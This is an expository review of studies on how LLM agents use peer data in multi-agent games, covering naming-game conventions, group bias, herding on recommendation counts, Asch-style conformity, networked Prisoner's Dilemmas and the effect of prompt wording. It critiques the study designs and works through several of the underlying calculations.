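A reputation record helps only if the agent knows whose record it is reading. Peer data, meaning information on what other agents chose or earned, often comes without names, but it can still be useful because it shows what a typical player does. A visitor who sees every car keeping left should keep left too, even without knowing any of the drivers. The visitor has a good reason to match, so this isn't conformity, which means moving towards the choices of others when those choices give no good reason to. Popularity counts can also sway agents who gain nothing by matching, but when matching does benefit them, a group that ends up agreeing may simply be playing well.

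### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025, first posted in 2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of agents play the naming game. The program repeatedly draws two of 24 agents at random. Each picks one of ten letters, and both gain 100 points if the letters match or lose 50 if they don't. An agent's record lists both players' choices and the points from its own last five meetings.

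The prompt called every partner "Player 2" and described a 100-round game between two players, so an agent that had met five strangers saw what looked like the record of one erratic partner. The prompt also told the model to think step by step, but it asked for the answer before the reasons, and the program cut off replies after about six tokens (words or parts of words). The agents therefore chose without written reasoning.

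The models were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024. Groups of each model settled on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds of play by the whole population. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters also converged.

### How one match spreads

This example uses four invented agents to show how a group can agree without any agent seeing the whole group. Each agent picks the letter its partners have used most often. It breaks ties by picking a letter that has already earned it points or, if there is none, the latest one it saw. The last four columns show what each agent would pick next.

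| Meeting | Choices | Points each | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana F, Ben F | +100 | F | F | random | random |
| 2 | Cal P, Dee X | −50 | F | F | X | P |
| 3 | Ana F, Cal X | −50 | F | F | F | P |
| 4 | Ben F, Dee P | −50 | F | F | F | F |

Ana and Ben matched on F by luck. Both keep F after their next meeting fails, because it has worked before. Cal and Dee have not matched on any letter, so they adopt the one they saw last. After four meetings, all four agents would pick F.

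This doesn't work if agents only copy their latest partner. In meeting 3, Ana would switch to X and Cal would switch to F, so F would have no more users than before. Once every agent has played, the number of agents about to use each letter never changes, so a group in which everyone copies this way can't reach agreement.

Llama 3.1 came close to being such a copier. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured its choices after one and two meetings in a version with only two letters, Q and M. After a match, it repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch, it switched to the partner's letter 97.3% of the time. When a mismatch followed a match, it still switched from Q to M 94% of the time and from M to Q 84% of the time.

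The groups still agreed, so the departures from copying must matter. Most of the large departures favoured M. After two mismatches in a row, Llama 3.1 picked M 85% of the time when its latest partner had used M, but picked Q only 45% of the time when the partner had used Q. All 40 of its groups settled on M.

Random departures from copying can also produce agreement, because an agent that happens to keep its letter may convert a partner who copies it. Convergence therefore doesn't prove that agents use more than their last meeting. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of randomness depends on the model. They used a version of the game where agents answered yes or no to a proposed word. Groups of 150 Phi-3 agents had not agreed after 175,000 meetings when their answers had almost no randomness,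 but agreed much sooner when the answers were more random, while randomness had the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B agents.

Alternatively, the models may have learned from their training data how such games go. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 models the rules. Most models' output identified the game as a coordination game and included the advice to repeat a choice after a success. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that agents that always repeated their first successful choice would prevent agreement across the population, because different pairs would settle on different letters. They also asked models whether the game was with one player or a population, and every answer was one player.

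The reply seems right about locking in, and Llama 3.1 clearly didn't do it. An agent also can't tell which letter to pick just from knowing the type of game. But agents could still get their rule for reacting to their records from prior knowledge, so the critics have a point if the question is whether the agents worked out that rule themselves.

### Beliefs or rewards

The naming game distinguishes belief learning from reinforcement learning fairly well, because after one mismatch only a belief learner has a reason to prefer the partner's letter to the other eight untried letters.

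*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared belief learning with reinforcement learning in 432 runs with 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, who could each meet only three fixed neighbours. A belief learner that counts partners' choices predicted the agents' moves better than a reinforcement learner, whether the record covered two, five or ten meetings. But the prompt told agents to analyse their history and decide which letter was most likely to succeed. That is nearly an instruction to form beliefs, so the result can't show that agents would do so unprompted.

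Longer records made agreement harder. In the four networks without tight clusters, agents matched in 99.6% of the final meetings when the record covered two meetings and in 85.2% when it covered ten. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that long records preserve choices that partners have since abandoned. An agent that gave recent meetings more weight would be less affected.

### Favourite letters and stubborn minorities

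If agents have no preference between the two letters, groups should settle on each equally often. The table shows how often a single agent with an empty record picked M and how many of 40 groups settled on M. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which every ordinary agent started with a record full of one letter and some committed agents always played the other. They show how many committed agents it took to switch the group to their letter.

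| Model | Picks M alone | Groups settling on M | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

A group can have a strong preference even when a single agent has practically none, as with the three Llama models. Flint Ashery and colleagues count Claude as another case, but a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

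A minority that converts the majority may look like evidence of weak judgement, but good learners with short records would also give way. With two letters, an agent should pick the one its next partner is more likely to use. If it has only its record to go on, that is the letter most of its last five partners used. Let x be the share of all choices that go to the new letter. The chance that at least three of five partners used it is

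f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

If p is the committed share, a large group can stay at x only when

x = p + (1 − p) · f(x).

This has a solution in which most ordinary agents keep the old letter only when p is below about 16.5%. Above that, the new letter takes over. The Llama 3 agents in this test had a record of three meetings, for which the tipping point is about 11%. If agents copied only their latest partner, a single committed agent would eventually convert everyone.

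Claude's 5 of 24, or 21%, is fairly close to this benchmark for both letters. Llama 3.1 is far from it in both directions, since it abandoned Q without any committed agents and gave up M only when 42% of the group was committed to Q. Llama 2 shows the clearest failure to learn. When 15 of 24 agents were committed to Q, most of an ordinary agent's partners used Q, but the group still didn't fully switch within the time allowed.

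### Larger groups

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied what happens as the group grows. They replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. With two words and up to five past meetings, only 1,365 records are possible, so they extracted each model's choice probabilities for every record. They then used those probabilities to simulate groups, which let them run thousands of agents with little compute.

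Playing in a group could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Llama 3.1 agents with empty records preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more settled on "gay" more often. Which word a group favoured also depended on the model. Between "her" and "his", QwQ and Phi-4 groups favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

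The favoured word won more often as groups grew, until it won every time the group reached agreement. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and 100% of runs at four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Luck explains much of this. If 24 agents each choose between two words at random, the share choosing one of them typically differs from half by about 10 percentage points, which is enough to give the less favoured word an early lead. With 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a point, so even a slight bias in how agents respond to their records can decide the outcome.

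For very large groups, Flint and colleagues drop luck from the calculation altogether. If x_k is the share of agents whose record is k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term counts agents whose record changes from k to something else, and the second counts agents who acquire it. For some models and words, agreement on only one of the two words survives a small disturbance. For others both kinds of agreement are stable, and the starting point determines which one the group reaches. Large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" never agreed at all.

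*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that an outcome that is the same in every run is no longer an arbitrary convention. Such an outcome is also weaker evidence of learning from the record, because the model's leanings fix the result before the first meeting, even though each agent may be responding sensibly to its partners.

Larger groups can still be vulnerable to committed agents. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using the same choice probabilities. When any two agents could meet, the median share of committed agents needed to replace the favoured word was 17% for GPT-4o, 24% for Llama 3.1, 29% for Phi-4 and 44% for QwQ. The median share needed to replace the other word was 10%, 0.2%, 26% and 23%, respectively. Experiments with people have found a tipping point of about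 25%.

In a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed was 16% when they were placed at random and 3% when they held the best-connected positions. An ordinary agent can't tell from its record that it keeps meeting the same few partners, because the record doesn't identify them.

### Forecasting a crowd

In the naming game, an agent sees its partners' choices one at a time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, instead gave agents the total number of people who had attended an event. An agent that attends receives

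θ + βN − p,

where θ is its own value for the event, N is the number of others attending, β is the strength of the network effect and p is the price. It should attend if this is at least zero.

The paper illustrates the game with six people whose own values are 1 to 6, a price of 4.4 and a network strength of 0.5. Persons 5 and 6 would attend even alone. Their attendance makes it worthwhile for person 4, who gets 4 + 1 − 4.4 = 0.6, and then for person 3. Person 2 stays out:

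| Person | Others attending | Payoff from attending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 3.1 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 2.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 1.5 − 4.4 = 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 + 2 − 4.4 = −0.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 − 4.4 = −1.4 |

If everyone forecasts that persons 3 to 6 will attend, exactly those four do. Economists call this a fulfilled expectation equilibrium. Players who know the rules and everyone's values can work out this equilibrium without a record of past rounds.

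Liu and colleagues gave 50 GPT-5 agents values from 0 to 49 and set the network strength to 0.25 or 0.75. They chose prices at which equilibrium attendance should be 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and asked each agent to forecast attendance. Without a record, the average forecast was too low at low prices and too high at high prices. This is partly unavoidable at the extremes, because a forecast can't sensibly be above 50 or below 0.

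The benchmark is also inexact. At a price of 42.49 and a network strength of 0.75, the paper puts equilibrium attendance at 30. But if N counts only the other people attending, as in the six-person case, the agent with value 20 would get 20 + 0.75 × 29 − 42.49 = −0.74 and stay away, making the equilibrium 27. If N includes the agent itself, forecasts of 27, 28, 29 and 30 can all come true. With the weaker network effect, the discrepancy is only one person, so the benchmark could account for some of the larger error under strong network effects.

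### Steady and irregular records

Other agents played the game repeatedly with a changing price and saw some of the earlier rounds. The price rose steadily, fell steadily, or swung up and down. On the "converging" path, the swings got smaller, so that equilibrium attendance was 0, 50, 10, 40, 20 and 30 in turn. The "diverging" path used the same prices in reverse order.

The table gives the root mean square error of the forecasts, in people. This is a typical error that gives large misses extra weight, and it increases both when the average forecast is wrong and when the agents disagree. In each pair of numbers, the first is for a record of one round and the second for the longest record. (The paper gives the longest as six rounds in one place and thirteen in another.)

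| Price path | Network strength 0.25 | Network strength 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Rising | 6.2 → 2.2 | 11.1 → 5.2 |
| Falling | 9.0 → 2.5 | 17.2 → 5.0 |
| Converging | 15.9 → 6.5 | 18.7 → 13.9 |
| Diverging | 17.2 → 4.3 | 18.7 → 9.1 |

The agents missed the equilibrium in every condition, but long records with a steady trend brought them much closer to it and to one another. Liu and colleagues conclude that irregular records gave limited help. That is fair for the converging path, where agents shown even the longest record did hardly better than agents shown none. On the diverging path, though, a long record made the error much smaller than it was without a record.

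A record of one round was worse than no record in six of the eight cases. This would be expected if forecasts stay too close to the latest attendance. On a steady path, equilibrium attendance changes by 10 people each round, so repeating the last figure gives an error of 10. On the irregular paths, repeating it gives a root mean square error of 33.

A steady trend could help an agent learn how attendance depends on price, or it could just be easy to continue. If attendance has been 0, 10, 20 and 30, an agent can forecast 40 without looking at the price.

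The poor results on the converging path favour the second explanation. In equilibrium, attendance falls in a straight line as the price rises, so any two past rounds are enough to find the line, whatever order they come in. The converging path should be especially easy because it starts with the highest and lowest prices, so an agent that had learned the relationship would only need to interpolate between them in later rounds.

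But the agents' records showed actual rather than equilibrium attendance. Actual attendance depends on the agents' forecasts, particularly when the network effect is strong. If they forecast badly after the first big swing, attendance differed from the equilibrium, and that misleading figure went into the record for the next round. The irregular records may therefore have been less informative as well as harder to continue.

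An experimenter could separate these explanations by writing the record instead of letting the agents' play produce it. Every agent would see the same pairs of price and attendance, all on the equilibrium line, followed by the same new price. Half would see the pairs in a steady order and half in an irregular one. The order should not change the forecasts of agents that use the relationship between price and attendance, but it should change the forecasts of agents that continue the latest numbers.

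## Conformity to peers when matching them does not pay

In the naming game, an agent follows its partners because matching earns points. When matching earns nothing, other players' choices can still be worth following as evidence, just as a visitor who knows nothing about two restaurants may sensibly pick the fuller one. Psychologists call this informational influence. Under normative influence, people go along with others to win approval or avoid conflict, even when they learn nothing from them. Following good evidence isn't conformity, so an experiment on conformity has to establish how much an agent could reasonably have learned from its peers.

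### Peers as evidence

Suppose one of two answers, A or B, is right. Players guess in turn. Each sees all earlier guesses and gets a private hint that is right two thirds of the time. The first two players get hints for A and guess A, and the third gets a hint for B. Each hint doubles the odds of the answer it favours, so two hints for A and one for B make the odds 2 to 1 for A. The third player should guess A despite the hint, and so should everyone after that. This is an information cascade. The first two hints are both wrong one time in nine, and everyone then guesses wrong even though each player has reasoned correctly.

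Language models seem to enter cascades less readily than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee gave models a herding experiment previously run with financial professionals. The models followed their own hint 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), agents overreacted to hints that contradicted their existing beliefs, so it took a stronger consensus to start a cascade, which may explain the difference.

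*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) estimates how much weight nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, gave to their own hint and to the verdicts of one to three advisers. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 for each. When hints and advisers were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. When both were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight of more than 1.55 and their own hint 0.81. The paper likens this to normative influence, but it may have barely reduced the models' accuracy. In the 55% trials where one answer was more probable, they chose it 94% to 100% of the time. When a hint contradicts a single adviser, both answers are equally probable, so siding with the adviser doesn't lower expected accuracy.

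### A vote with no right answer

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate normative influence by asking whether a meeting of 20 people should display an apple or a banana, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and listed other participants who all preferred the other fruit. The researchers varied a statement about the circumstances of the vote.

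Four of the six models switched fruit more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but switched much more often when the vote would count in a performance evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B reacted to none of the changes.

A named ballot adds no evidence about fruit, so informational influence can't explain these differences. But someone whose colleagues will evaluate the vote has a good reason to agree with them, especially on such a minor question. The models may simply have responded sensibly to the incentive in the story. *In Search of Machine Normativity* suggests that a better test would put models among real agents that can reward or punish disagreement.

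### Forty-eight new songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let the agents produce the peer data themselves. They adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unknown songs from online markets, some of which showed how many times each song had been downloaded. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and used only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one to others, with no reward for agreeing with other agents.

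For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing any recommendations. In each of the other 16 worlds, 720 agents chose one after another and saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents in that world. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and eight listed the most recommended songs first (strong influence).

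Let p_w(i) be song i's share of all recommendations in world w. Divergence measures how far the shares in a world moved from those in the independent world:

D(w) = Σᵢ p_w(i) · log [p_w(i) / p_ind(i)]

The researchers added half a recommendation to every song in this calculation so that no share was zero. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds run in the same way. With 48 songs and eight worlds, which form 28 pairs, it is

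U = (1/48) Σᵢ (1/28) Σ |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|,

where the inner sum runs over all pairs of worlds j and k. An invented example with three songs illustrates the difference between the two measures:

| | Song 1 | Song 2 | Song 3 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 50% | 30% | 20% | |
| World A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.20 |
| World B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.34 |

Worlds A and B differ by 60, 55 and 5 percentage points, so unpredictability is 0.40. If B had ended up identical to A, both would still diverge from the independent world by 0.20, but unpredictability would be zero. High unpredictability therefore means the winner depended on chance early on.

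Recommendation counts changed the outcome for every model. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as either.

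Unpredictability under strong influence averaged 0.0239, compared with 0.0028 between two random halves of the independent world. These numbers look small because each is an average over 48 songs, so even two worlds with no recommended songs in common would score only 2/48, or 0.042. The averages therefore correspond to an overlap of about 43% between the recommendations in two parallel worlds, and about 93% between those in two halves of the independent world.

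### Early luck and later correction

The next table compares two predictors of a song's popularity under strong influence. The first is its share in the independent world, and the second is its share among the first 30 agents in the same strong-influence world, used to predict its share among all later agents. The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Population | Independent share | First 30 agents |
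|---|---|---|
| People | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the songs that the first 30 agents recommended stayed on top, almost regardless of how popular those songs were independently. The figures for GPT-5 are weaker evidence of conformity, because GPT-5's early and late agents may simply have liked the same songs.

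Following the counts may have been reasonable when agents picked titles, because they hadn't read any lyrics yet and each recommendation came from an agent that had. But a count is poor evidence because it leaves out how many agents read the song. Suppose 100 of 200 readers recommend one song and 9 of 10 recommend another. The first song has the higher count, although a much larger share of readers recommended the second. A good song also stays at zero if no agent opens it.

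Some of the herding evidently came from the limit on how many songs agents could read. When they could read 12 songs instead of four, mean divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for all 13 models. The counts were also visible while agents judged the lyrics, so they could have swayed those judgements too. Hiding the counts at one stage or the other would separate the two effects. Showing the number of readers as well would test whether agents can use better evidence.

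Later agents can correct mistaken early choices, because they also read the lyrics and can recommend what they like. To check for this, Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. Among people, the second half matched that ranking better than the first in 15 of 16 worlds. Among models, the match improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence. The researchers note that a longer run might still show correction.

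More capable models tended to follow the counts less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and a general capability score was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Most of the higher-scoring models were also reasoning models, so it is hard to tell whether capability or reasoning matters. The highest-scoring model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. Hashemi and colleagues expect newer models to be less susceptible on simple tasks like this one.

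The comparison with people is much weaker than the comparison among models. People in the Music Lab listened to songs by real bands, chose how many to hear, and downloaded songs, whereas the models recommended them. In the weak-influence condition, people saw a grid and the models saw a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human results as a qualitative benchmark.

The divergence measure may also exaggerate the gap. Even without any influence, the models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. Divergence becomes very large when a song with almost no independent recommendations turns into a hit, which can happen more easily when many songs start with almost none.

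### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Unlike the song experiment, where nobody can say which recommendations were right, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) used questions with one correct answer, following Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about 32% of the time.

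The researchers tested 12 open models from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion weights, on nine sets of questions about science, logic and line lengths. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly alone. They then asked those questions again in a new prompt, which showed seven scripted "participants" all giving the same wrong answer, and the model had to reply with just a letter. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time.

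Seven matching answers can be strong evidence, so that figure alone doesn't establish conformity. For example, a model might be 70% sure of B on a four-option question and give each other option 10%. If peers are right half the time, answer independently, and spread their errors evenly, each vote for C makes C three times as likely relative to B. Seven votes multiply the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187, so the model should switch to C. The prompt gave no information about how reliable or independent the peers were, so a model could reasonably switch or stay. Models also switched more on the tasks they found harder, as one would expect if they treated the answers as evidence.

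Giving the peers an identity made the test more informative. In one version, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled every peer as Blue or Green. In the others, the peers were AI assistants or humans, or belonged to the model's own family or to GPT. The table gives the percentage of wrong switches:

| Labels | Peers from the model's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
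| Blue or Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |

A model might have some reason to think humans or GPT models are better or worse at these questions. The colours carry no such information, and swapping them gave nearly the same results, so the gap between 16.4% and 4.2% is good evidence of an influence unrelated to accuracy. People showed a much larger effect in a 1990 experiment, going along with a wrong majority 58% of the time when it came from their own group and 8% when it came from another.

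One dissenting peer had little effect on the models' conformity on average. With unlabelled peers, their conformity rate went from 13.3% to 14.1%. Models with at least 27 billion weights improved slightly, and several smaller ones got worse. In Asch's experiment, by contrast, a single ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

Averaged over the three kinds of label, a correct ally from the *other* group raised the rate of wrong switches towards the model's own group from 16.7% to 21.4%. This is hard to justify as a use of evidence, because the ally's vote is evidence for the right answer unless the other group is usually wrong. Perhaps mixing the labels makes the division between the groups more noticeable.

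A safety credential had a stronger effect than group membership. When the prompt described both the model and the wrong majority as certified or trained to be safe, the models switched 23.5% of the time, rising to 35.8% if the correct ally lacked the credential. Safety training is weak evidence that someone can answer a science question, so this looks like misplaced trust.

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering halved the basic rate to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. With colours, 8.0% of answers still switched towards the model's own group and 4.8% towards the other group. Each question was a separate trial, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn over several rounds that its group is unreliable.

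### Neighbours in a social dilemma

In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used LLM agents to recreate a human experiment in which players on a network played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Each player made one choice per round, which applied to all neighbours. One network was a grid of 625 players with about four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The prompt listed the choices and points of the agent and each neighbour from the previous round.

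When two players both cooperated, each got 7 points. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got any points. A player with k cooperating neighbours therefore earns 7k points by cooperating and 10k by defecting. Matching cooperative neighbours loses the player 3k points in that round, and the loss grows with the number of neighbours who cooperate. Cooperating can increase the player's total only if the neighbours reward it later.

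The researchers tried nine open models on the grid and continued with Llama 4, whose average came closest to the human data. The table gives average cooperation in per cent, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. In the "changing" condition, players got new neighbours every round.

| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8 (17.0) | 29.1 (6.9) |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5 (15.8) | 31.4 (14.8) |
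| Grid, changing | 29.2 (20.9) | 23.8 (4.7) |
| Uneven, changing | 32.2 (20.9) | 36.1 (8.9) |

Group cooperation fell early and then stayed fairly stable, resembling the human pattern. This resemblance is less impressive because the researchers picked the best match out of nine models that behaved very differently.

Individual agents were less like people. Llama 4 agents varied far less than human players, except on the fixed uneven network. The researchers also simulated players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the human average. On the fixed uneven network and the changing grid, these simulated players matched the spread of human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did.

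People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did, while Llama 4's reactions were often steeper and didn't follow a straight line. After an agent on the fixed grid had cooperated, its chance of cooperating again typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After it had defected, it became less likely to cooperate as more neighbours cooperated, which is the opposite of conformity and is consistent with playing for the extra 3 points per cooperating neighbour.

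Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human data, but the reactions to neighbours still differed. A simulation can evidently match a group's average even if its agents use the record differently from people. Because the record contained both choices and points, the experiment can't distinguish agents who return cooperation from agents who copy whichever neighbour earned most.

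### When the model recognises the experiment

A model may also know how such experiments are supposed to turn out. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), first posted in September 2025, makes this objection to simulations of human groups in general. The last column of the table applies the paper's six principles to the song experiment, which appeared after the period that the paper's audit covers.

| Principle | What it requires | Song experiment |
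|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | Met |
| Interaction | Agents react to each other or to an environment that others have changed | Met, through the counts |
| Memory | Agents keep and update information over time | Not met, since each agent acts once |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | Apparently met |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | Untested |
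| Realism | The researchers compare claims about people with human data | Met, but with different songs and tasks |

The audit covers 576 studies. Six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, read the original instructions and tried to name the experiment and its expected result. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall, and in about 84% for both strategic games and studies of conformity. In a smaller review of only 39 papers, which used older models, the figure was 50.8%.

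The researchers also repeated a study of herding with GPT-4o mini. The original prompt stated how many other agents had chosen each answer. In the new design, the model discussed the question with agents that favoured a particular answer, and had to infer their opinions from what they wrote. The model changed its answer less often in the new design (the odds differed by a factor of 1.54), and in some settings the herd effect disappeared.

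Recognition may not be the reason, because a discussion conveys the majority's view less clearly than a count does. An agent that treats its peers' answers as evidence should therefore also change its answer less. The researchers tested some of the principles separately in another experiment, on friendships and enmities among three agents. Adding interaction alone made almost no difference, while hiding the purpose of the experiment made a large one. They did not report separate results of this kind for herding.

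The objection clearly applies to the apple-and-banana and seven-peer experiments, where the researchers wrote the peers' answers in advance. Even there, recognition can't be the whole explanation. A model acting out Asch's experiment from memory should also have reproduced its best-known follow-up, in which having a single ally nearly stopped people from conforming, but the models did not show this effect.

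The song experiment is harder to dismiss as recall of a known study. A model that recognises the Music Lab might follow the counts because it knows that people did, but it can't know which new song should win, and different songs won in different worlds. More capable models also followed the counts less, though they are presumably more likely to recognise the experiment.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues labelled the options green and brown to make their game harder to recognise. But they kept the payoff table and much of the wording of the original instructions, and didn't report whether agents still recognised the game. An agent that did, and relied on what it already knew about the game, could produce a plausible cooperation rate without using its neighbours' choices.

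*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies that make claims only about groups of machines. That exemption covers the finding that these models herd when they see recommendation counts, but not the finding that they herd more than people do. Settling the comparison with people would require a human experiment with the same lyrics and task.

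## Separating learning from the effect of wording

A small effect of wording on an agent's first move can grow over a game, because each choice becomes part of the record that both players read before their next move. By the last round, this effect can look like something the agents learned by playing.

Suppose two agents follow permanent retaliation, so that both defect for the rest of the game once either has defected. Neither estimates anything about the other. Under one wording of the instructions, an agent that has seen no defection still defects by mistake 1% of the time, and under another wording 10% of the time. An agent cooperates in round t only if all 2(t − 1) earlier choices were cooperative and it makes no mistake itself. If ε is the chance of a mistake, the probability of that is

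(1 − ε)²ᵗ⁻¹.

| Round | Cooperation, ε = 1% | Cooperation, ε = 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 2 | 97% | 73% | 24 |
| 4 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| 10 | 83% | 14% | 69 |

An experimenter who used only the second wording would see cooperation fall from 90% to 14% and could easily report that the agents had learned to defect.

### Three versions of one persona

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues published the most direct test of this problem, using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 each played against a copy of themselves and against four scripted opponents: tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. Each condition had 30 runs.

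The prompt gave each agent a persona, a short description of the character it should play. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a two-column table. The prose version told the agent to maximize its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and adjust its strategy "to gain advantage while staying competitive". The list and table gave the same instructions in nearly the same words. In other runs, the researchers kept the prose persona and varied either the game description or the layout of the record.

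The table shows how these changes affected cooperation between two copies of a model, in percentage points. The last two rows give the size of the largest difference between any two versions, and "n.s." marks differences that weren't statistically significant.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona, prose to table | −1.2 (n.s.) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
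| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 8.8 |
| Layout of the record | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

The fall in GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98.2% to 23.0%, mentioned in the first section, lowered each player's score by an average of 1.48 points per round. The bulleted persona changed a few words as well as the layout, turning "while staying competitive" into a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive". But the tabular persona contains that instruction too, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as much with the table as with prose, so those words alone can't explain the fall. Gemini's cooperation fell by about 36 percentage points with both the bullets and the table, as one would expect if the wording mattered more than the layout.

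Two of the study's experiments explain the rules in somewhat different words, and this apparently changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at least 17 points, an effect that was probably unintended. In the persona experiment, which used standard terms, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona. In the other experiment, which used the same persona, its cooperation under the standard description can't have been above 80.7%, because describing the game in moral terms raised it by 19.3 points.

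### Layout and content

The prompt showed the record as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics such as cooperation rates. GPT-5.2 cooperated most with a plain table. Sentences lowered its cooperation by 6.2 points without the statistics and by 3.0 points with them.

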